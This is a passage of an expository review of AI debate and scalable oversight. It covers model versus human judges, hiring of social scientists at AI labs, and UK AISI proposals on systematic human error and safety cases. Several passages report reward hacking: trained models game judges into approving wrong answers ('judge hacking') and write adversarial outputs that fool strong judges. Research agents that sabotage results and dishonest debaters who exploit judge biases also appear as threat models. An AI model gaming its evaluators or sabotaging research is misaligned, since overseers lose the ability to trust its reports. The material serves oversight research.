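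Shared training data could help or harm a model judge. Models from the same developer have probably learned from much of the same text, so they may hold the same false beliefs, and neither debater would then correct the judge. But a judge may also follow a related model's reasoning more easily than a person would. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge and debater came from the same developer, so their results can't separate these effects. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that people supervising a superhuman system might fail in different ways from their model judge.

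Models also have biases that people may not share, or may have to a different degree. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked eight models to choose the better of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest model and 12% to 15% from the four MiniMax models, which were among the more capable. More capable models were also less biased toward answers with meaningless padding, but some of the bias remained. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems that wrote more were more persuasive to people, so length probably influences human judges too. But a 150-word limit that keeps one model from being overwhelmed might be too strict or too generous for a person.

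Repeated verdicts from one model provide much less information than their number suggests. Yang and colleagues estimated how strongly errors were correlated when the same model judged the same question several times, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. On one set of questions, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. If the correlation is ρ, then n verdicts are worth about

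n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.95, five verdicts are worth only 1.04. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. By contrast, combining verdicts helped a good deal with the human judges of Khan and colleagues.

Model judges also differ a great deal from one another. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics against judges that stayed fixed. Three of the judges were of similar size but came from different developers. Over 100 to 150 steps of training, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 16% to 47% for the first, from 27% to 89% for the second and from 28% to 76% for the third. One approved answer gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41, a mistake that anybody who redid the addition would catch. The study is a preprint with one human author, an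 AI model did its computations and prepared the manuscript, and all the judges were small by current standards, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, if models of similar size can differ this much, a result from one of them is a poor guide to how people would perform.

Models don't get tired as people do. Zhang and colleagues treat a person's reliability as depending on effort, mental load, expertise and fatigue. In their analysis, additional checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also spread the person's effort more thinly and give them more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. They also ran simulations in which a model took the person's place, but note that these can't show how reliable people are. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the assessments shrank because Alice had learned to write solutions that received less scrutiny. The cause wasn't fatigue,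 since the judge was the same throughout and had no memory of earlier problems. A tired person might become less careful even if the solutions didn't change.

Models also have no close equivalent of a political conviction that someone has held for decades. Training may give a model opinions, and an experimenter can instruct it to hold a particular belief. But the experiment would then measure how the model follows that instruction, which may not resemble how people respond when a debater challenges something they care about.

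These differences matter most for claims that debate works. Some failures are informative whoever the judge is. For example, a critic who can change position in the final turn would have an unfair advantage over a human debater too. Researchers can use model judges to find such faults without recruiting people, then test the remaining rules with human judges. But they shouldn't reject every rule that fails with a model judge, because a person might have checked a claim that the model accepted.

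### If models will do the judging in practice

Differences between people and models matter less if people won't judge most debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of AI systems to provide rewards for training the next. People would design the rules, audit the results and revise the rules where necessary. Experiments with model judges would then resemble that training more closely than experiments with human judges would.

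Model judges are worth studying directly because no plausible number of people could supply all the verdicts. The 2018 proposal also relied on a model for most training verdicts, but that model was to learn from human verdicts, which gave it a standard to meet. An ordinary language model instructed to act as judge has no such connection to what careful people would decide. The hope in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* was that whenever people relied on an answer, a person would ultimately have understood why it was correct, but this no longer holds if models judge every debate.

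On mathematics problems, researchers can check a model judge's decisions against known answers. Writing quality and open-ended research have no answer key, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model's judgments instead. This would catch errors that the stronger model doesn't share. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against judges that reason before deciding scored well by learning to write adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored well on a widely used benchmark, even when the judge was a strong model such as GPT-4.1. If the same outputs mislead both the weaker and the stronger judge, their agreement doesn't show that the weaker one is right.

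So people would still have to validate the model judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton mention audits without describing how to run one, but the experiments suggest several requirements.

People should judge the same debates as the model, including debates from late in training. A model that judges well before the debaters are trained may judge badly afterwards, because they have learned what persuades it. Auditors should also look beyond a random sample for arguments that the model accepts and careful people reject, since further training could make even rare ones common. They should record whether the model more often rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones, because the two errors have different effects.

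Each debate needs verdicts from several people, who must have enough time to check the arguments. Yang and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On one set of questions, people agreed with one another at 0.92 and the best model agreed with them at 0.75, so the model had room for improvement. On a set of technical questions, the figures were 0.56 for people and 0.62 for the best model, so the model had matched the human standard, but people agreed too little for that standard to be reliable.

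Some of the debates should have known answers, because otherwise an error that people and the model share would look like a success. Developers would also have to repeat the validation whenever they replaced the judge. Yang and colleagues found that moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next clearly improved results on two of their four question sets. No other step from one model to the next produced a statistically reliable improvement.

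The amount of human work depends on how rare the errors must be. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen debates, researchers can be 95% confident that its error rate on such debates is below about 1%. Five people spending 15 minutes on each debate would need 375 hours in total. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 debates without a mistake and 3,750 hours. Both figures are well below the 12,800 hours people would need to judge a single training run of 51,200 debates.

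But these calculations assume that the human verdicts are correct. If careful people disagree on 5% of the debates, comparing the model with any one of them can't show that it is wrong less than 1% of the time, however many debates they judge. Researchers would first have to make the human verdicts more reliable, by finding better judges, training them or combining their verdicts.

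## Where the social scientists hired by AI organisations worked

Checking a model judge against people requires researchers who can run experiments with people. OpenAI set out to hire such researchers in 2019, and at least one member of its debate team seems to have had that training. By 2020 that member was working on training language models to follow people's preferences. Public examples suggest that AI organisations have since employed social and cognitive scientists mostly to study models, users or the economy, and only occasionally to study how well people judge.

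### The posts OpenAI advertised in 2019

OpenAI announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* on 19 February 2019 and used the same page to invite applications for full-time jobs. The company wanted people who understood human cognition, behaviour and ethics and could design rigorous experiments. They didn't need to know machine learning, since the experiments would involve only people. Irving and Askell thought most AI safety researchers' background in machine learning wasn't enough for the work.

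In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell expected the work to grow and to require many social science researchers. If an AI system needed tens of thousands of human judges, somebody would have to train them, compare their performance and decide whose verdicts should count for more.

OpenAI could easily get advice, but its advisers had their own research, and it wanted people to run these experiments full time. OpenAI researchers helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and continued to meet regularly to discuss the subject. Irving and Askell thanked many people for conversations, including Philip Tetlock, who had studied superforecasters, and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths.

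It is harder to establish who took the posts. The best evidence is the membership of OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team, which ran the physics debates in the second half of 2019. Barnes and colleagues named Irving, Christiano, Barnes and Long Ouyang as the four main researchers. Irving and Christiano had proposed debate, and Barnes had previously been research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, according to Filan's introduction of her.

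Stanford CoCoLab, a cognitive science laboratory, lists Ouyang as a former graduate student and postdoctoral researcher. It names a department for most of its other former graduate students but not for him. According to LawZero's short biography *Noah Goodman*, the professor whose lab it is works in both psychology and computer science and combines behavioural experiments with methods from statistics and machine learning. Ouyang therefore probably had the mix of skills OpenAI needed. That is an inference from where he trained, and so is the idea that he came to OpenAI because of the advertisement.

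Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought, came from the same lab, and the OpenAI team thanked him for helpful conversations. So both organisations testing human judgement in 2019 had drawn on one university lab. Perhaps few people had suitable skills and wanted to do this work, or perhaps the researchers mostly recruited people they knew.

The OpenAI team soon had less use for an experimental social scientist. It had first planned a statistical comparison of verdicts from online workers, the kind of study psychologists learn to design. It then switched to looking for failures in its own debates, where knowledge of sampling and statistics mattered much less. For this it needed people who could argue well about physics, and it used its own members and a few contractors.

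### From judging debates to preference data

Ouyang's later publications, listed in the bibliography *Long Ouyang*, include a 2020 paper on learning to summarise from human feedback and two 2021 papers, one on summarising books and the other on answering questions with the help of a web browser. He was also the first author of *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT.

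InstructGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that was better at doing what users asked. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word in a text, so it might respond to an instruction by repeating it. In an interview reported in *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), Ouyang described how his team changed this. People wrote good responses to a collection of instructions, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The team then applied RLHF, with people ranking several of the model's responses to the same instruction.

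The method worked very well. People preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang concluded that money could be better spent on human feedback than on computing power. Andresen was writing for Scale AI, which had an obvious interest in that conclusion because it had recruited some of the people who did the ranking.

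Ouyang moved from the debate team to the InstructGPT paper. As first author he presumably did a large share of the work, but the paper lists Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike as the team's leaders.

The debate team wanted to know whether human judges could tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, so it needed questions with known answers. The InstructGPT team wanted to know which responses people preferred, and mostly used their rankings as training data. Researchers can't tell from a ranking whether the person who made it was fooled by a well-written mistake. A social scientist can be useful in both projects, for example by writing clear instructions for the people who do the ranking.

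Ouyang kept working on oversight. In the project on books, people judged summaries of short passages, and the model then summarised the summaries, so nobody had to read a whole book to supervise the model. In another of his 2022 papers, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a model wrote criticisms of an answer to help people find its flaws. This is close to debate, except that nobody defends the answer.

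### What the authors of the call did next

The other people behind the 2019 work also moved on.

| Person | Part in the 2019 work | Later positions |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Co-wrote the call and worked on the debate team | DeepMind, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute |
| Amanda Askell | Co-wrote the call | Anthropic |
| Beth Barnes | Worked on the debate team | Founder of METR, which measures what AI systems can do |
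| Paul Christiano | Worked on the debate team | Alignment Research Center, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Long Ouyang | Worked on the debate team | Stayed at OpenAI to work on human feedback |

Three of the five, Askell, Christiano and Ouyang, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Askell and Christiano had left OpenAI by the time it appeared at a conference in late 2022.

Irving continued to work most closely on debate, but much of his published work on it since then has been theoretical. He wrote the doubly-efficient debate protocol with Brown-Cohen and colleagues. At the UK institute, he worked with Buhl and colleagues to outline how debate could support a safety argument. His position there gives him some influence over what others study, and the institute has since offered grants for cognitive science.

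Askell trained as a philosopher, not an experimental psychologist. At Anthropic she became known for work on the character of its Claude models, meaning the values and manner that developers try to give a model. This work follows naturally from an interest in human values, but it doesn't involve measuring how accurately people judge arguments.

Both continued to advise on debate research. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, about the experiment that trained Claude 2 debaters and a judge together, thanks Askell and Irving among others for help and feedback. The New York University researchers who ran debates with human judges thanked Askell, Barnes, Christiano and Irving for contributions or advice. Quanta Magazine described the people who took up debate after 2019 as a small group of computer scientists and linguists. Experiments with human judges therefore continued, but mainly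 at a university rather than in the posts OpenAI had advertised.

### "0-2 per year"

In a July 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, told social scientists not to expect many jobs of this kind. Gates was close to an ideal applicant, with a doctorate in computational cognitive science, past collaborations with AI researchers at Berkeley and experience running an experiment with thousands of participants. The post's title begins *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* and also lists governance, support roles and community building as options (Gates, 2022).

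Gates thought that people had misread the 2019 call because of its title. The term "social scientists" includes anthropologists, sociologists and economists, but Gates would have advertised for quantitative cognitive scientists or neuroscientists with a doctorate who could program, analyse data, work with machine learning researchers and sometimes publish in computer science journals. Openings for such people numbered perhaps "0-2 per year". An economist with a master's degree and no programming experience would find no openings.

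The figure is an impression, and Gates put a question mark after it. The post names three employers. OpenAI had been hiring in 2019, and so had Ought, before it turned to building a research assistant. DeepMind was hiring one person to help with human experiments, and had apparently stopped taking applications. Even at two a year, there would have been about seven positions in the three and a half years after the call.

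Somebody who had applied to DeepMind told Gates that the early stages included questions about neural networks and tests in coding and algorithms, but no questions about research with human subjects. This account is second-hand and concerns one unnamed applicant. Later interviews may well have covered experiments, but an applicant who failed the early tests wouldn't have reached them. A psychologist who took the 2019 advertisement literally and had never studied machine learning would probably have failed those tests.

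Gates wasn't surprised by the tests, and there is a reasonable case for them. OpenAI didn't ask for knowledge of machine learning because its proposed experiments involved no machines. An experiment in which people judge or work with a language model needs someone who can run it. Employers could have paired a psychologist with a programmer, as Irving and Askell had recommended, but an employer with only one post to fill was safer looking for both skills in the same person.

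Gates accepted the criticism that the post treated the number of jobs as a measure of how much work there was to do. An organisation might need a hundred social scientists but have money for only two. One commenter on the post guessed that AI safety could absorb 5,000 or more social science researchers over 30 years, across universities, governments and companies. Most of the work the commenter suggested was about policy and organisations and had little to do with judging arguments.

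Gates had also tried to create such work. In an earlier post, *Seeking social science students / collaborators interested in AI existential risks*, Gates looked for people to work on research questions that combined social science and AI safety. Gates found the questions surprisingly difficult to compile, and was less enthusiastic about them than about bringing other people into the field. Gates went on to found Arkose, an organisation that helps machine learning researchers move into AI safety, and later joined the AI safety organisation FAR.AI as head of content.

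### What later hires have studied

Biographies and job advertisements can show what kinds of work exist but not how many people do each kind, because they don't cover everyone.

Rater assistance, in which an AI system helps a person check another AI system's output, is the closest to what Irving and Askell had in mind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), Sophie Bridgers, a cognitive scientist, and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people who were checking facts. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. An AI assistant also made the people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it gave its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

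This study directly tests how well people judge, and a machine learning experiment without people couldn't have produced its practical result. It also fits the finding from the debates about stories that people relied mostly on the quotations. However, the assistant wasn't trying to deceive anyone and no opponent argued against it, so the study tests how people use imperfect help, which is only part of what a debate judge has to do.

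Work on persuasion also measures how people respond to arguments. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, AI systems changed more minds than champion debaters did. These experiments meet the standards of social science that Irving and Askell wanted, but they measure how far opinions move, not whether opinions move towards the truth.

Other cognitive scientists have moved from studying people to studying models. Felix Binder, who has a background in cognitive science, works on "model psychology" and model character at Meta, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He wants to intervene early in training to shape a model's values and identity so that they last through later stages. Andrew Lampinen studied how people learn new things quickly for his doctorate at Stanford, then worked at Google DeepMind and later at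 Anthropic, according to episode 180 of the Stanford Psychology Podcast. His research connects cognitive science with AI. The methods of psychology transfer to models, and a model is in some ways an easier subject than a person, because a researcher can repeat an experiment on it thousands of times.

Economists have separate roles. OpenAI advertised for a *Researcher, Economic Impacts* who can run rigorous experiments and supplement the numbers with methods such as surveys. The advertisement calls a doctorate in economics or another social science "a plus" and suggests that the job might suit an academic on a year's sabbatical. OpenAI wanted some of the same experimental skills in 2019, but for a different purpose.

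OpenAI has turned partly to outside experts on user wellbeing. In October 2025 it announced a council of eight, including psychologists, to advise on healthy use of its products. The council members are advisers, like the social scientists whom Irving and Askell consulted, and they focus on how AI affects its users.

Most of these jobs fit some reading of the title "AI safety needs social scientists", and several matter a good deal for safety. Among these examples, only Bridgers and colleagues measure how accurately people can check what an AI system tells them.

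### Why so few of them studied judges

No organisation has publicly explained the outcome, so any account of it has to combine documented decisions with guesses about motives. Some of the proposed causes came too late to explain the earliest events. OpenAI's debate team reported its last rule changes in December 2020, and Ouyang was already publishing on human feedback that year.

Barnes and Christiano gave one reason. After running into obfuscated arguments, they expected theory or machine learning experiments to help more with their next problem than experiments with people. Irving's later theoretical papers fit that judgement. The decision made sense for people who wanted to know whether debate could work at all, but it left most of Irving and Askell's seven questions unanswered. A psychologist could have studied whether good judges in one subject are good in another, and whether training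 helps, without waiting for a solution to obfuscated arguments.

Preference training had a commercial appeal that debate lacked. In the interview that Andresen reported, Ouyang said that his team had researched it for some time before OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. As the launch approached, a team member suggested making the models easier to use. The team saw early signs that reinforcement learning worked and put much more effort into it. By November 2022, InstructGPT models were the default on OpenAI's paid service.

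All of that is documented, but nobody has said that OpenAI took people away from debate to do it. Preference training may also have attracted researchers partly for scientific reasons. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, which was responsible for making AI systems do what people want. At the end of 2019, the debate team was still finding failures too easily to start serious testing, whereas preference training gave clear results. Researchers might have chosen preference training even without a product to sell. The commercial explanation fits the scale of the later investment better than it fits Ouyang's original move.

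The narrow job description helps to explain why organisations hired few social scientists, and why those they hired could also do machine learning. It doesn't explain what those people then worked on. Ouyang probably fitted the description, but he spent most of his time on something other than judges. The description may have affected their work indirectly, since somebody who can train models has more choice of projects than somebody who can only run experiments with people.

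Some suitable people may not have wanted the work. Gates said that running human experiments designed to imitate AI systems as closely as possible sounded "not fun", because it wasn't really about understanding people, which was why Gates had gone into psychology. This is only one person's view, but the point is plausible. An experiment on debate rules is closer to engineering than to science, as Irving and Askell had said, and may be harder to publish in a psychology journal. Cognitive scientists of this kind also had good alternatives. Of the 21 former members whom Stanford CoCoLab lists, ten had become assistant professors, though the list doesn't show which offers they turned down.

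Julian Michael, who worked on the New York University experiments, told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that researchers had only recently made language models good enough at debating to see some results. This can explain why people stopped playing the debaters after about 2023, but not why so few social scientists had studied judges in the four years before. If anything, better models should have made social scientists' work easier, because they no longer had to train people to lie.

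The low cost of model judges better explains the years since 2023. A laboratory that can get tens of thousands of verdicts from a model within days has little reason to wait months for a few hundred from people. The jobs have changed accordingly. The first duty listed in a recent OpenAI advertisement for a safety oversight researcher is to develop AI models that monitor other AI systems for misuse and misalignment. Another is to improve models' ability to reason about human values, a subject on which OpenAI planned in 2019 to question people.

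Cost is a good reason to use models for most verdicts, but not to leave people out altogether. Five people would need a total of 375 hours to check a model's verdicts on 300 debates, which would cost about $11,000 at $30 an hour. A company that spends far more than that on training could afford to repeat the check for every new judge. It would also need someone who can choose the people, write their instructions and interpret their disagreements, and that person's salary would probably cost more than the verdicts.

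## Systematic judge error: the case restated by the UK AI Security Institute

AI organisations had mostly given social scientists other work, but in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, returned to the question of human judges. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had co-written the 2019 call. Both the institute and the AI company Anthropic saw it as a weakness of debate that people may keep making the same mistakes. Irving's post that May, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, started from this problem and looked for debate rules that would still work with such judges.

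### Why more verdicts don't help

A systematic error is a mistake that judges tend to make in the same direction, for example because they share a bias. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, describes such errors as a challenge for scalable oversight in general. Collecting more verdicts averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose 70% of people would pick the wrong answer to some question. A developer could estimate that share to within about 9 percentage points from 100 verdicts and to within about 1 from 10,000, but most people would still pick the wrong answer.

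The same problem limits juries, because Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independent errors. If each of 11 independent judges has a chance p of being right, the chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, added up from k = 6 to k = 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. If all 11 judges make exactly the same mistakes, however, they vote as one person, and the jury adds nothing.

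Real juries fall somewhere in between. Yang and colleagues tested a correction for shared errors on juries of language models. It lets the chance of a right verdict vary from question to question, so that some questions mislead most of the jury. Predictions that assumed independence typically missed the juries' real accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points, while the corrected predictions typically missed by less than 1. Applied to the 11 judges, the correction gives these results for a majority vote:

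| Correlation between judges' errors | Each judge right 60% of the time | Each judge right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 75% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| 1 (identical) | 60% | 40% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between judges' errors removes about two thirds of the benefit of a jury. Choosing more accurate judges may not fix this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that more accurate model judges did not necessarily make more independent errors, and that mixing different kinds of model helped most. Human judges might be more varied than models, but they can also share misconceptions.

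The last column matters because a dishonest debater may steer the dispute to a question that people get right only 40% of the time. On such a question, replacing one judge with 11 independent ones makes a correct verdict less likely.

### Changing the protocol instead of the people

Irving's proposal starts from an ideal procedure, M, that would answer a hard question by breaking it into many small ones and asking people to answer them. M is impractical to run in full, and debate is a shortcut to the answer M would give. He represents the people as H, which takes a question and returns an answer that may vary each time. Debate can be safe only if M(H), the full procedure with those people answering, would be safe.

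M can ask the same question several times if H's answers are noisy, but has to ask different questions if H is systematically wrong. For example, people who misjudge a probability may do better when asked how many cases in a thousand would turn out a certain way. But choosing better questions requires knowing where people go wrong, which is often unknown.

Irving therefore suggested the weaker assumption that people are wrong about at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, and nobody knows which ones. Under this assumption, the debate has an extra rule, "Bob rejection". Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her.

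1. Bob picks out a set of questions on which he rejects the human answers.
2. The set may cover at most a fraction ε of all questions.
3. If the debate depends on a question in the set, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

Bob can use this rule to correct people's mistakes, but if he is dishonest he can also use it to overturn right answers, so Alice wins only if her argument would hold up without the answers he can overturn. Suppose she cites ten sound studies, any six of which would establish her conclusion, and Bob can reject the human verdicts on three. She still has seven, which is enough, but she would lose if her conclusion needed all ten. Prover-estimator debate also favours arguments that don't depend on every step.

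Bob can't write out his whole set in advance, because it could contain an enormous number of questions. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and ask Cliff about each question when it comes up. Testing Cliff on a random sample of questions shows whether he rejects too many. However, Cliff would have to think through a great deal before the debate, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid that.

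It also matters which questions count towards ε. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer so many disputes into that 1% that people would be wrong about most of the questions they judged. Counting only questions that arise in debates between trained systems would avoid this problem, but people would then have to be reliable on questions that may be very strange.

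A commenter on the post raised the related objection that the questions that matter to one debate may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If Bob is allowed to reject 1% of a million questions, he can reject 10,000, which could easily include all 50 that Alice's argument relies on. The objection seems to apply to the protocol as Irving described it, because Bob's copy is saved after the topic is known. Measuring ε separately for each debate would limit Bob's power, but it requires people to be reliable on every topic.

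The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers to compare with. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. This would find the largest allowance for error that still permits useful progress, but it wouldn't show that people's real error rate is below it.

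This gives experiments on people a more specific purpose than they had in 2019. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether judges were good enough for debate to work. The later post calls for plausible assumptions about people that experiments can test and theorists can use in proofs. A finding that judges are right 90% of the time would not be enough, because the theorist also needs to know how the errors are distributed.

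### Human judgement in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. After training the agent through debate, the developer would have to defend four claims:

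1. Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play.
2. At that level of play, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The second claim depends directly on human judgement. Buhl and colleagues assume that human verdicts, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions judges face. The third claim also depends on human judgement, because the system would keep learning from these verdicts.

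They made this easier by choosing a setting that excludes questions about values and keeps to research topics on which they expect people to have less systematic bias. The setting is also meant to be "low-stakes", so that a few errors do little damage before further training corrects them. For example, if no single decision could lose more than 0.01% of what is at stake, 100 decisions between updates could lose at most 1%.

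But the agent's work would include research on alignment. In a forum comment, Irving gave automated safety research as an example of a subject on which judges may be biased, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. He warned that such a bias could make even the full procedure unsafe, and then it wouldn't matter how well debate approximated it. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

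### How few judgements a debate might need

If human verdicts are scarce and fallible, it helps to use a method that needs few of them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduced Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

Suppose checking an answer takes a million small logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts them all or gives the number of one step he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes about 20 bits because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The judge also looks up Alice's result for that step and its two inputs, which adds three bits, for a total of about 23. A check with a trillion steps would require only about 43 bits.

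No method can do much better, because answering a question that depends on every bit of a million-bit input requires reading at least about 20 bits. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that debate can efficiently settle exactly those problems for which the number of bits read grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length.

Most of the 20 bits counted as human judgements only tell the judge where to look, and the judge then checks one step. Because it is a single step, a developer could afford to have a panel of experts check it. But the verdict on that step decides the whole debate, so a systematic error there is just as harmful as before. The theorem assumes a judge who always checks the step correctly and debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how many consultations a debate would need if it also depended on human values.

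Li and colleagues also designed their protocol to consult human judgement as rarely as possible. They represent human judgement as a function that gives a fixed yes or no to each question. This makes the mathematics manageable, but the function repeats a widely shared mistake as consistently as a correct judgement.

### The Alignment Project's questions for cognitive scientists

The institute's Alignment Project tries to bring researchers from other fields into work on alignment. Irving gave a keynote talk, *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, at its conference in October 2025. Its research agenda for cognitive science, UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, credits Irving and Askell's 2019 paper as the inspiration for eight problems. These are about human raters in general, with debate as one method among several:

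- Does giving more weight to confident ratings, or to raters whose confidence is usually justified, improve training?
- Does pooling several people's ratings help?
- Do people rate better after discussing their preferences?
- Is it worth giving raters more time if they then provide fewer ratings?
- Can people tell from the style of an AI system's answer, or from its internal workings, whether to trust it?
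- Does questioning the system help, and which questions work best?
- How should people use weaker AI assistants without ignoring them or trusting them too much?
- If one copy of a system criticises another, can people tell which is right?

The list rests on the assumption that answers have a quality somebody could in principle know, even if the raters can't see it. This avoids having to decide whose values count. The list also leaves out whether judging skill carries over between subjects and whether training improves it, two of the 2019 questions that matter most for finding "superjudges". The agenda's eight problems are examples, so researchers could still propose studying both.

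The first three would mainly reduce random errors and may not help with systematic ones. Weighting by confidence works if people feel less sure when they are wrong, but it would strengthen the error on a question where a bias makes people both wrong and confident. The effect of discussion is harder to predict, because one member may correct the others or persuade them of a mistake. Experiments have begun to measure the effects of both voting and deliberation. An experiment that included questions known to mislead most people would be more informative about systematic errors than one that reported only average accuracy.

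UK AISI also wants researchers to run oversight methods with human participants where language models aren't yet capable enough. It proposes testing prover-estimator debate with people and studying experimentally whether small changes in the inputs greatly change the results. These proposals are very close to what Irving and Askell wanted in 2019. In another comment, Irving said the institute also hoped to build more datasets that test for obfuscated arguments.

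There is now money for such work, though it is unclear how much will go to the study of human judges. In 2025 the institute was offering academics and non-profit organisations grants of up to £200,000. By February 2026, the Alignment Project had reportedly funded 60 projects with £27 million, but it covers many fields besides cognitive science.

Researchers at the institute make a broader case in *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues). They argue that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment, from choosing training data to overseeing finished systems, but that few people have studied them closely. They name five bottlenecks: biased judgement that depends on context, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. Debate mainly addresses the lack of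 expertise, and its success depends partly on the first bottleneck.

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, is a "call to arms" for cognitive scientists. It cites Irving and Askell's paper, published seven years earlier, and says that cognitive science has still had only a limited role in how companies develop the most advanced AI systems. Voudouris and colleagues hope to attract anthropologists as well as psychologists. The workshop's speakers include Noah Goodman, whose Stanford laboratory trained Long Ouyang of OpenAI's debate team. Two of the proposal's four main questions, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones and what human feedback measures, are about the accuracy of judges. The other two are about which values AI systems should follow and how AI changes people's values.

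### Subtasks that divide the experts

In May 2026, researchers at the institute questioned whether better judges would be enough. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. They argue that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no agent deliberately sabotaged the work.

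Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and people judge them in systematically flawed ways. For example, researchers may deliberately train a small model to misbehave and then test whether they can detect it. Someone must then judge how much the result reveals about a much more capable system. Debate and similar methods can break the overall assessment into smaller questions, but that judgment may be one of them, and experts may still disagree about it. Bowkis and colleagues say that breaking up the task is useful as long as people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but they don't know how often this is true of alignment research.

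Training makes such errors harder to find. If developers reward agents for research reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss, which is how judge hacking develops. Agents may also make mistakes no human researcher would, so reviewers may not think to look for them.

Combining the evidence creates another problem, like that of a jury whose members share an error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is safe but all rely on the same assumption about how AI agents behave. If each paper alone doubled the odds of safety, ten independent papers would multiply them by 1,024. But if the shared assumption is the main source of doubt, the ten together may do little more than double the odds. Ordinary debate has no good way to account for this, because it reduces a claim to a chain of deductions and examines one link.

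Scientists in many fields eventually discover errors like these when later experiments fail. But an overly optimistic safety assessment might lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. This is also a reason to doubt that automated alignment research is as low-stakes as the safety-case sketch assumes. A false result does no harm inside an isolated data centre, but it could do a great deal of harm if people relied on it to approve the next system.

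Bowkis and colleagues support selecting and training judges, designing better ways to present the work, and organising structured discussion among experts. But they expect these measures to be insufficient, because human judgement has limits that no training can remove. Their argument is mostly conceptual, and they don't test how much any of these measures would help. Social scientists could run those tests, and the results would show how much of the problem theorists still need to solve.

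They suggest two kinds of test. The first uses tasks that experts find easy to judge and laypeople find hard, so researchers can see whether a method helps the laypeople by checking their judgments against the experts'. This is practical, but it leaves out the questions that divide experts. The second uses research projects that finished too recently for the AI system to have learned about them in training. Experts may have disagreed about such a project while it was under way, and the results can show who was right.

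## Whether debate corrects human beliefs or rewards rhetoric

Three newer experiments come closer than the debates about stories to testing judges who hold mistaken beliefs or have weaknesses a debater can exploit. In two of them, people answered a question before and after a debate, and more of them were right afterwards. In the third, verdicts moved towards whichever debater used rhetorical tricks. The results are compatible, because a debate can improve people's answers on average and still reward a debater for style.

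### Covid claims and opposing beliefs

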